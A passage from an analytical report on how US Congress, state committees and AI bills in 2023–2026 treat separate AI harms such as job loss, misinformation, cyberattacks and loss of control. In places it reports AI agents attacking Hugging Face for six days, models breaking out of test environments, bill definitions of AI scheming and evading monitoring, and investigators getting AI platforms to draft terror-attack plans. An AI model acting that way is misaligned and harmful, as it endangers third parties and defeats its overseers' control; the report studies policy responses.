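- **Inevitability.** Booker said there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and Blumenthal thought a pause was not going to happen. Leach argued that this belief led senators to rule out slowing development before they had considered it.
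- **National rivalry.** Witnesses and senators presented American companies as the defenders of American values, usually against China, and light regulation as the American way to support them.

Leach studied how the technology industry influences senators' thinking about AI. Leach did not code whether speakers merged harms and did not report how often each theme appeared. One researcher did the sorting while looking for views the industry favoured, so it is less surprising that the themes suit the industry.

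The description of witnesses as "overwhelmingly" from the technology industry is also too strong. Leach counted ten industry representatives among 16 participants, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses. It identifies eight solely as representatives of technology companies and three, including Marcus, partly as such. Another three represented news publishers or broadcasters.

Leach argued that the focus on future benefits sidelined people already harmed by AI, such as older Americans targeted by scammers and communities affected by its environmental damage. The May 2023 hearing transcript only partly supports this, since Blumenthal mentioned impersonation fraud and housing discrimination in his opening statement and Padilla spent most of his time on bias and language. The transcript supports the environmental example much better, because no senator took up Marcus's comment about the climate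 impact of training a separate model for every country.

The later hearings in the series were narrower. One covered journalism and another covered election deepfakes. The four witnesses at the deepfakes hearing were the heads of three technology companies and David Scanlan, the secretary of state of New Hampshire, where a robocall with a cloned voice of President Biden had told Democrats not to vote in the January 2024 primary. Because Scanlan runs the state's elections, senators could ask him what happened, who had the power to stop it and what the law lacked. Nobody could have answered those questions in May 2023 for all the harms that senators had listed. The theme of rivalry still came up when Rijul Gupta, one of the company heads, warned against copying China's approach to regulation.

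### From restraint to rivalry, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate for the Commerce Committee's hearing *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Republicans now controlled the chamber. All four witnesses ran or helped run technology companies. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that they urged a hands-off approach, a marked change for Altman. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, said the discussion had moved from reining in AI to building it out. thezvi added that Altman acted as if AI had no major downside, "not even technological unemployment".

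The same priority dominated two House hearings that spring and summer. At the 21 May hearing, Republicans criticised the European Union's AI Act and stressed staying ahead of China, according to Hendrix (2025) in *Transcript*. Adam Thierer, one of the writers who had complained that extinction gets most of the attention, testified. The transcript of the 25 June hearing (U.S. Congress, 2025) opens with a warning that Chinese AI which looks neutral is "a weapon for authoritarian control".

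If anything crowded out AI harms in these hearings, it was competition with China, not extinction. The hearings spent less time on jobs, misinformation and loss of control as a result. This seems to reflect a change in party control much more than a change in public alarm, since Americans did not become less worried about AI over the same period. But party control does not explain everything, because Leach also found the rivalry theme in hearings that Democrats ran.

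Even the June hearing, where Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark testified, covered more than China. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by thezvi, quotes Wildeford's summary of three "interlocking" problems: competition with China, loss of control over superintelligence, and mass unemployment. Wildeford connected the problems but described each separately, which is a useful example of discussing several harms without merging them.

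Hearings in 2026 show how differently committees could approach the same subject:

| Hearing | Main subject | What legislators or witnesses raised |
|---|---|---|
| **Senate Commerce, science subcommittee, 3 March** | AI in health care, manufacturing and robotics | Industry witnesses presented AI as a way to fill labour shortages |
| **Senate Banking, 11 June** | Innovation, affordability and American dominance | Advanced chips reaching China; risks to the economy |
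| **Senate Commerce, telecommunications subcommittee, summer** | AI and communications networks | Federal testing of frontier models by security experts |

The March hearing was titled "Less Hype, More Help", and Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) described it as a deliberate move away from doomsday scenarios. Witnesses talked about jobs as vacancies that AI could fill. Senators who heard only this account would have no reason to ask about the young programmers who can't find work.

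The Banking hearing covered risks more directly, but it combined two different kinds. The Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked about chips going to China and about the danger that the public would have to pay if the AI industry failed. Sarah Myers West testified that the industry endangers the economy whether or not there is a financial bubble, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). The security and economic risks are separate problems with separate remedies, such as export controls for chips and financial supervision for a bubble. A letter to the chairman, which the Senate Banking Committee published three days earlier, complained that no Trump administration officials would testify.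 Senators therefore could not question the people who carry out the policy.

At the telecommunications hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell argued that federal agencies had to lead the testing of frontier models. She wanted experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security to take part, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Her proposed test programme would cover several dangers, with each kind of expert testing for a different one. This matches remedies to harms better than Altman's licence or Welch's commission.

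The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 brought much more attention to loss of control. *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (International Business Times, 2026) reported a Senate investigation of OpenAI. Senator Sanders planned a private briefing for senators of both parties with Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack, and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

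A vivid case can also draw attention to a harm outside the four. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reported in November that the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee was preparing hearings after government investigators got all four of the most-used AI platforms to draft plans for a terrorist attack. This fits the idea that incidents set the agenda, but it does not show misallocation, because legislators might be right to look into a demonstrated danger. These examples also do not show that committees neglected jobs or cybersecurity in 2026, since other committees may have held hearings on each alone.

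### How committees divide the subject

House and Senate rules assign each committee a list of subjects. A bill normally goes to the committee whose subjects it mostly concerns, though in the House several committees may share it. People use AI in most of those subjects, so many committees deal with it at once.

Senators at the May 2023 hearing repeatedly referred to work elsewhere:

- Klobuchar chaired the Rules Committee and concentrated on election misinformation because it was part of her job there.
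- Coons announced hearings on patents and copyright in the intellectual property subcommittee, which he chaired.
- Blackburn said the Commerce and Judiciary committees would both have to decide on privacy.
- Padilla was going back and forth to the Homeland Security Committee, which was holding its own hearing on the government's use of AI that morning.
- Blumenthal mentioned classified briefings in the Armed Services Committee and said national security would have to wait for another day.

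This division works against merging harms. A senator can list ten harms in an opening statement, but the elections committee still writes election rules and the intellectual property subcommittee still holds the copyright hearing. AI work remains spread across committees. The House Judiciary Committee has a subcommittee with AI in its name, but the House Energy and Commerce Committee's communications subcommittee produced *AI in the Everyday* (2025), and the House Oversight Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee produced *White House Policy on AI* (2024).

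Dividing AI issues among committees makes some of them harder to address. Blumenthal called job loss his biggest nightmare, but he could do little about it because his subcommittee had no authority over job training, which belongs to the Senate's labour committee, or unemployment insurance, which belongs to the Finance Committee. No committee has an obvious claim to loss of control. Sanders discussed it with researchers on a panel in April 2026, which Citizen Portal's automated summary, *Researchers on Sanders panel* (2026), lists under the labour committee. Energy and Commerce and Homeland Security could also claim it, so each committee can easily leave the work to another.

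No committee has the job of comparing the harms either, a gap like the one the Environmental Protection Agency's advisers complained of in 1990. Congress is therefore less likely to confuse AI harms with one another than the merging hypothesis suggests, but it may spend years on a minor one because an active committee happens to be responsible for it. *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a new caucus with members from different committees, though caucuses cannot approve bills.

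### Eighteen state reports

Many state governments set up one committee to study AI as a whole. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found such committees in 31 states and analysed the 18 that had published reports. Fifteen of the 18 gave responsible governance as a purpose, 11 gave economic growth, and 10 gave better government services.

The researchers scored how fully each report covered AI's benefits and risks in nine areas. A report got no points for leaving a subject out, one for a brief mention and two for real discussion. Across the 18 reports, benefits to government services got 30 of 36 possible points and risks got 21. In health the scores were 23 and 17, and in agriculture the reports named no risks. The gap between benefits and risks was far too large to be due to chance.

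Migineishvili and colleagues then compared the risks in the reports with those in the research literature behind the MIT taxonomy. These are the shares of documents that mention each risk, however briefly:

| Risk | Research literature | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm** | 57% | 16% |
| **Inequality and lower employment quality** | 41% | 44% |
| **False or misleading information** | 37% | 44% |
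| **Disinformation, surveillance and influence** | 51% | 50% |
| **AI pursuing its own goals** | 48% | 0% |
| **Unequal performance across groups** | 17% | 50% |
| **Lack of transparency** | 33% | 50% |

The paper's text gives 13 per cent for cyberattacks, but its table gives 16. The table is probably right, because three of 18 reports is just under 17 per cent and no whole number of reports comes to 13 per cent.

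The zero for AI pursuing its own goals would almost never occur by chance if the state committees had shared the researchers' interests. But the comparison is uneven, because the literature consists of documents written to classify AI's risks, while many of the state committees wanted advice on using AI in their own offices. A state that runs schools and hospitals has good reason to begin with bias and privacy. All the reports also came out before the attack on Hugging Face. The state lawmakers' letter of September 2026 suggests that interest in loss of control has since grown in at least some legislatures.

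The low figure for cyberattacks is harder to excuse, because hackers attack the hospitals, courts and benefit systems that states run. Security weaknesses in AI systems themselves also appeared in only 16 per cent of the reports. Security was arguably the clearest case of the committees overlooking one of their own responsibilities.

Fear of AI does not explain these priorities, because the reports were generally optimistic and industry contributed heavily to them. Of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Yet the reports recommended the kind of general measures that the merging hypothesis attributes to alarm. Migineishvili and colleagues found that committees often listed remedies separately from the risks they were meant to reduce. Popular proposals included AI education, risk assessment and transparency,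 and several reports mainly recommended more study. Georgia's committee, for example, wanted the state to keep monitoring and updating its laws but did not say which ones. Such a recommendation offers little to a legislator drafting a bill to protect hospital networks or help laid-off workers.

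## Bills that cover one harm and bills that cover many

A state committee can recommend transparency without deciding whom it would protect, but a bill's sponsors must specify which harms it covers and what companies or agencies have to do about them. A single-harm bill targets one kind of harm, while a combined bill puts several under one definition, agency or duty. One of the main federal proposals on advanced AI from 2025 and 2026 includes job loss in a shared definition but contains no measure against it. The later proposals mostly leave job loss out, which avoids that mismatch but does nothing more for people who lose their jobs.

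### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the 2023 hearing with Sam Altman, introduced a combined bill on 29 September 2025. The text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), uses the term "adverse AI incident" for any of these:

- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist group or another adversary of the US government will turn AI into a weapon
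- a threat to critical infrastructure
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- scheming, meaning that an AI system deceives its designers or operators
- an attempt at any of the above

Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold only the largest models reach, would have to join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a model without doing so would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would test the models, report the results to their developers, and within 360 days send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. It would also have to draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

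These duties fit loss of control best, but they are weaker than the fine suggests. The ban on release applies only to companies that do not take part in the programme, so a company could fail every test, release the model and still comply. Hawley and Blumenthal also defined a loss-of-control scenario so loosely that it covers any AI system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". A shop's chatbot that offers a refund against its instructions would qualify, even though its owner could correct it in minutes.

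Testing would also help against some cyberattacks. The Energy Department has experience of classified work because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and its testers would have to try to break through a model's safeguards as a skilled attacker would. But an ordinary criminal gang is not clearly an "adversary" of the government, so its attack would count only if it threatened critical infrastructure, which a break-in at one small firm would not.

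The bill has almost nothing for workers. An evaluator can find out that a model writes good code, but not how many firms will stop hiring junior programmers because of it. Employers' separate, lawful decisions are also hard to describe as an "incident". The Energy Department has no role in unemployment insurance or retraining. Workers would get only a passage in the yearly plan on whether the tested systems could threaten competition, including in labour markets. The senators also joined civil liberties, competition and labour markets with "and" in the definition of an incident, so a lawyer could argue that an incident must damage all three.

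Of all the bills, this one fits the merging hypothesis most closely, because it lists unlike harms, imposes one duty for all of them, and leaves one harm with no remedy. Hawley and Blumenthal could fairly reply that they designed the programme to gather data for Congress, not to solve every problem. Hawley also seems not to have thought the bill dealt with job loss, because five weeks later he and Senator Mark Warner introduced a separate bill to collect figures on AI-related layoffs from employers. The evaluation bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and appears to have stayed there.

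### How the workforce title disappeared

A bill that covers several harms can still address each one separately. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists its four titles as frontier AI, workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. Trahan justified the four titles together, citing threats to "our national security, our safety, and our workforce", but the drafters gave each subject its own provisions.

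At least one of those provisions suited its harm well. According to a report on the news site ArcaMax, the draft would have extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 until fiscal 2035. That law lets companies share information about cyber threats without risking an antitrust case, which helps against attackers whether or not they use AI.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

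Seven weeks later, in the month of the attack on Hugging Face, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which kept only the frontier AI part. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, described the bill as the core of the June draft without the workforce, cybersecurity and research sections, which its author guessed had been there for "horse-trading". The author also thought that far fewer people doubted the need for AI oversight that week than the week before.

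This sequence supports the last step in the merging argument, that effort goes to the harm with the vivid example. The two sponsors included a workforce title in June but left it out in July, after AI agents had attacked a company. But a narrower bill is also easier to pass. A workforce title would normally involve the House committee on education and the workforce, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that even the short bill went to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science. The sponsors may have dropped the other titles to save time. They also did not merge job loss with another harm when they dropped it, so if workers lost out, it was because the sponsors chose between harms.

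### What FRONTIER covers

The main term in the FRONTIER Act is "catastrophic risk". A model poses one if it could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

1. The model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
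2. Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers both loss of control and cyberattacks, but most real cyberattacks would fall far below its threshold. Each of the 2025 intrusions that used Anthropic's coding tool, for example, almost certainly did less than $1 billion of damage. The bill would therefore do little for a hospital that an ordinary criminal attacks with a model's help.

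The sponsors used a separate term, "critical safety incident", for smaller failures. It covers any loss of control of a frontier model, with no minimum damage, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports and write the rules, with 180 days to finish the most important ones (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

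Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need an assessment from a licensed verification organisation. These duties fit the harms in the definition because they would show whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, protects its model weights and knows what to do after an incident.

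The definitions do not include job loss or misinformation, and no duty addresses them. The omission would matter in one place, when verification organisations judge whether a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. The definitions do not limit those benefits, so a developer could presumably count the labour its model saves, but an assessor would have no category for the jobs lost.

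Two details would suit developers and look like the result of lobbying, though neither proves that a company asked for it. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. As training methods improve, a dangerous model may need less computing power in a few years than it does now. The sponsors also excluded falls in share prices from the definition of property damage.

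### MONITOR and SAFE AI

Trahan has since published a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal partner, and two other proposals have also appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in what the regulator would do.

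Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The opening of his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service on 3 December, describes the target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". The approval requirement is close to the licence that Altman proposed in 2023 and has the same limit. A licence applies to a model and not to its uses, so it could stop the release of a model that helps terrorists but could not stop an employer from replacing staff with an approved one.

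The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". She named threats to public safety, critical infrastructure, national security and "the systems we all depend on". The last phrase could cover almost anything, but her examples all concern AI agents or attacks, and she did not mention jobs or misinformation.

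Several of the duties would have applied directly to the Hugging Face case:

- Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally, so a regulator would not have to wait for a release.
- Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. Hugging Face could have sought damages without showing that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack it.
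- Regulators could require "meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast a company's models grow more capable. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

Limits on growth are the only measure in these bills that might also slow job loss, by delaying models that could replace more workers. Most of the duties would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

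| | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act, July version | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI-assisted cyberattack** | In the definition, in part; testing would help | In the definition, above a very high threshold; audits would help | Among the sponsors' examples; testing and liability would help |
| **Job loss** | In the definition; no measure against it | Absent | Absent from the sponsors' case; limits on growth might slow it |
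| **Misinformation and disinformation** | Absent | Absent | Absent from the sponsors' case |
| **Loss of control** | In the definition, very broadly; testing would help, but failing a test would not block release | In the definition; reporting and audits would help | Among the sponsors' examples; testing, oversight rules and liability would help |
| **Position in December 2026** | Senate Commerce Committee | House committees; Trahan has a revised version | Discussion draft |

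These bills became narrower between 2025 and 2026, while the duties they impose became stronger. Under the merging hypothesis, a year of louder public alarm should instead have produced longer lists of harms and vaguer duties. Real incidents probably helped sponsors be specific, because sponsors could ask what rule would have prevented each one.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these proposals that have not become law by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

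### A narrow definition and a broad one

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act took most of their definition from California. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion and almost the same three forms of incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted several differences between the June draft and the California and New York laws, including that the draft did not require the damage to come from a "single incident" and did not count a model deceiving its developers as a critical safety incident. The July bill does both, which brings it closer to the state laws on these points.

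With a narrow definition, a company knows what to test for, and readers of SB 53 are unlikely to think that California has dealt with unemployment. But a narrow definition can also exclude serious harm. Suppose criminals used one model in 2,000 separate thefts of $1 million each. None of the $2 billion in damage would count, because no single theft would come near the limit. California's rule on reporting loss of control is also narrower than the federal one, since it applies only if someone is killed or injured. The attack on Hugging Face apparently hurt nobody, so it would be reportable under SB 53 only if it met another condition, such as the one on deceptive models.

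The European Union's AI Act takes the broad approach. It defines "systemic risk" as a risk from the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

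The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole", which could cover almost anything, including mass unemployment. But the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which independent experts drafted in 2025, separates the harms again. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, but job loss is not on the required list. If the merging hypothesis were right about definitions, one this broad should have left developers with a duty too vague to follow.

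The two approaches are therefore much closer in practice than their definitions suggest. They differ in who separates the harms. California's legislators did it themselves, in public. In Europe, experts and officials did it, and they can update the list without a new law, but voters can't easily hold them to account. A broad definition does the most damage if nobody separates the harms it covers. Hawley and Blumenthal left that task to the Energy Department, which would have been poorly suited to decide what "healthy labor markets" require.

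The AI Act also has separate rules for other harms. Some cover software that employers use to hire or manage staff, so a European worker unfairly rejected by an algorithm does not have to rely on the definition of systemic risk. Others require people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial.

### Five bills about one harm

Single-harm bills in Congress cover most of what the combined bills leave out.

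| Bill | Harm | Sponsors | Main duties | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TAKE IT DOWN Act** | Sexual images published without consent | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Criminal penalties for publishing; platforms must remove images within 48 hours of a request | Law since May 2025 |
| **AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act** | Job loss | Hawley (R), Warner (D) | Large employers and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department | Introduced November 2025 |
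| **AI Fraud Accountability Act** | Fraud | Buchanan (R), Sheehy (R) | Ban on digital impersonation with intent to defraud; working group; cooperation with foreign police | Introduced in both chambers |
| **Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act** | Fraud | Klobuchar (D), Capito (R) | Ban on AI impersonation with intent to defraud; callers and texters disclose AI that imitates a human | Introduced in the Senate |
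| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Loss of control | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | A guaranteed means of shutting a model down | Introduced July 2026 |

Only the TAKE IT DOWN Act appears to have become law by December 2026. It applies to both real and AI-made intimate images. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule on platforms, which had until May 2026 to set up a way for people to make removal requests. Free-speech groups warned that platforms would delete lawful images to be safe. The harm the act addresses is not one of the four. It differs from disinformation, which works only if someone believes it, because a fake nude picture of a teenager humiliates her even if all her classmates know it is fake. Congress's one major AI law deals with a harm that the big campaign texts hardly mention.

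The Hawley–Warner bill is modest and well aimed. Employers would report how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many vacancies they had left unfilled, and how many workers they had retrained. The vacancy figure matters most if the harm falls first on young people who can't get hired. The bill's weakness is that each employer would decide whether AI had caused a layoff. A firm that wanted to impress investors might overstate its AI layoffs, and one that feared bad publicity might understate them. Even accurate figures would not support people who lost their jobs, but the Labor Department could use them to decide where training money should go.

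The fraud bills have a different problem, which is that fraud by telephone or internet is already a federal crime, whatever tools the fraudster uses. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes the Buchanan–Sheehy bill as covering "identifiable or imaginary" people, so it would apply to a cloned voice of a relative and to an invented bank official. The new ban would make some prosecutions simpler, but the working group and the help from foreign police could matter more, since many fraudsters operate from abroad. Klobuchar and Capito's disclosure rule would create a new requirement for honest callers, but criminals would ignore it.

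The case for a bill about one harm can also draw on other harms. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* justifies the kill switch with two events: the attack on Hugging Face, and the Commerce Department's use of an export law to shut down Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. The first was a loss of control, while in the second officials feared what people might do with the models. Citing both is sensible because a shutdown power would help in either situation. It would help less if nobody noticed the problem, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept going for six days.

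Single-harm bills thus tend to match remedy to harm better than the Risk Evaluation Act does, but the fraud bills show that a good match is not enough to make a bill useful.

### Which bills become law

If lawmakers agree more easily on one clear harm than on a long list, single-harm bills should pass more often. State figures seem to support this. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) counted 1,080 AI bills across the 50 states, of which governors had signed less than 11 per cent, compared with about 23 per cent of deepfake bills. The last two rows of the table are calculated from MultiState's other figures and assume that no bill falls under two subjects.

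| Subject | Bills | Became law | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deepfakes** | 301 | 68 | 23% |
| **State governments' own use of AI** | 64 | 13 | 20% |
| **Health care** | 83 | 9 | 11% |
| **All other AI bills** | 632 | At most 28 | At most 4% |
| **Total** | 1,080 | At most 118 | Under 11% |

MultiState also gave 68 as the number of laws on sexual deepfakes alone, which is probably a mistake, because the wider group includes laws in four states on commercial replicas of people. Some state sessions were still running, so the final rates for 2025 were probably a little higher. Legislators often introduce several versions of one proposal and pass only one, which lowers the rate for popular subjects.

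Deepfake bills passed at a higher rate than the other bills, and the gap is too large to be chance, but the number of harms in a bill explains it poorly. Health bills were also narrow. Nebraska's, for instance, stops insurers from letting AI alone decide whether to cover a treatment, and Illinois requires patients' consent before therapists use AI. But health bills passed at half the rate of deepfake bills. Bills on government use of AI passed at nearly the same rate as deepfake bills, though a single one might combine training, an inventory of systems and new offices.

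The cost to industry fits the table better. A ban on fake sexual images mainly burdens the people who make them, rules for state agencies burden the state, and health bills burden insurers and hospitals, which have lobbyists. MultiState attributed the low overall rate partly to industry pushback and called deepfakes an "easy target".

Two other explanations are hard to separate from cost:

- **Sympathetic victims.** The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2. Few members would want to explain a vote against a girl whose classmates had circulated fake pictures of her. A programmer who was never hired is harder to put in front of a committee, because she may not know that AI was the reason.
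- **Familiar criminal law.** Most states already punished people who published intimate images without consent, so legislators often had only to add artificial images to an existing crime. Laws on political deepfakes had no such base, and in October 2024 a federal judge blocked one of California's on free-speech grounds.

California is a better test of whether a bill's burden on companies matters more than its breadth, because Wiener wrote two bills on much the same catastrophic harms. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophes. SB 53, the lighter bill, became law. It mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The comparison isn't clean, because other things had also changed, including a report from experts whom Newsom had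 appointed. But it suggests that company lobbyists pay more attention to the duties a bill imposes than to how it defines the harms.

In Congress in 2026, narrow bills had no such advantage. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Committees approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The fraud bills had sympathetic victims, a familiar crime and sponsors in both chambers, but early in the year Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* still listed the Klobuchar–Capito bill as only introduced. Congress passes only a few per cent of bills on any subject, so even an uncontroversial bill is unlikely to pass if party leaders have no reason to schedule it.

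State legislators and members of Congress have thus enacted laws that cost industry little and were easy to defend. That is a misallocation if more serious harms are left waiting, but merging harms in public debate did not cause it. Someone who wanted a law on job loss would probably gain more from finding a version that employers can tolerate than from discussing job loss separately from extinction.

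### One name for all AI

Sponsors of these bills spent some effort on definitions. In September 2026, President Trump made the vocabulary harder to use by signing an executive order that told federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changed the name but not the legal definition.

That definition is broad. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors borrowed the usual federal definition, from a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. It would include a program that sorts benefit claims and a chatbot on a tax agency's website. Under the order, agencies should describe both as Super Intelligence.

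An official who testifies about "Super Intelligence in hospitals" may mean software that reads X-rays, but most people in the AI debate use the term for something else. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work by itself for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. The Future of Life Institute wants to ban systems of roughly this kind, so a senator who has just signed its statement may hear something very different from what the official meant.

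This is the most complete form of merging, because one term now covers all the harms, all the benefits and a technology that may not exist yet. Opponents of a ban on superintelligence could more easily make the false claim that its supporters also want to ban spam filters, and supporters would find it harder to explain their position. An agency's report might list a clerk who loses her job to scheduling software as a casualty of Super Intelligence, which would make an ordinary labour problem sound far-fetched. Researchers who count federal documents by searching for "artificial intelligence" will also miss some that agencies wrote after the order, unless they add the new term.

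So far the order has not affected how bills are drafted. It binds agencies, not Congress, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act kept "Artificial Intelligence" in the full title seven weeks later. Companies' duties would depend on thresholds and definitions, which a change of name does not alter. Even the White House uses the label for fairly specific work. Its "SI Force", as Hashim and colleagues call it, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, a demand clearly distinct from a rule about tax chatbots.

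## Federal attention compared with expert rankings of risk

The bills that make the news are a small part of what federal bodies have written about AI. For a wider comparison, researchers counted the federal documents that address each of 24 risks in one project, and in another asked experts how much damage each risk could do. The results suggest that the government has written a good deal about cyberattacks and disinformation and very little about job loss. It is much harder to show that this is a misallocation, and the figures contain little evidence that merging distinct harms in public debate caused it.

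### The documents and the experts

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, by Hung and colleagues, covers the 684 federal documents in the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA) whose last major step, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology maintains AGORA, which collects laws, bills, executive orders, regulations and agency papers that deal directly with AI.

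A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored every document on each of the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy. A document got the lowest score if it did not mention the risk, and the middle score if it had a few sentences on the risk but no specific measures. It got the top score, "good coverage", if it set out clear measures, usually in a paragraph or more. Breadth is the share of all documents that mention a risk. Depth is the share of those documents that got the top score.

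*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on the same 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons from each round. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so the panels differed in size. For example, 84 people claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 66 in inequality and job quality.

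For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was by September 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no additional measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. A disaster that killed nobody could therefore count as a catastrophe if it caused more than $100 billion in losses.

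### The four harms side by side

Hung and colleagues did not compare their counts with these odds, but the two projects share a taxonomy and several authors, so the categories match. The table shows documents with good coverage in brackets.

| Harm, and the MIT category used for it | Documents | Share of 684 | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
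| **AI-assisted cyberattack** (cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm) | 112 (48) | 16.4% (7.0%) | 21.0% | 12% |
| **Disinformation** (disinformation, surveillance and influence) | 130 (50) | 19.0% (7.3%) | Between 5 and 18% | Between 5 and 10% |
| **Misinformation** (false or misleading information) | 91 (25) | 13.3% (3.7%) | 12.8% | 7% |
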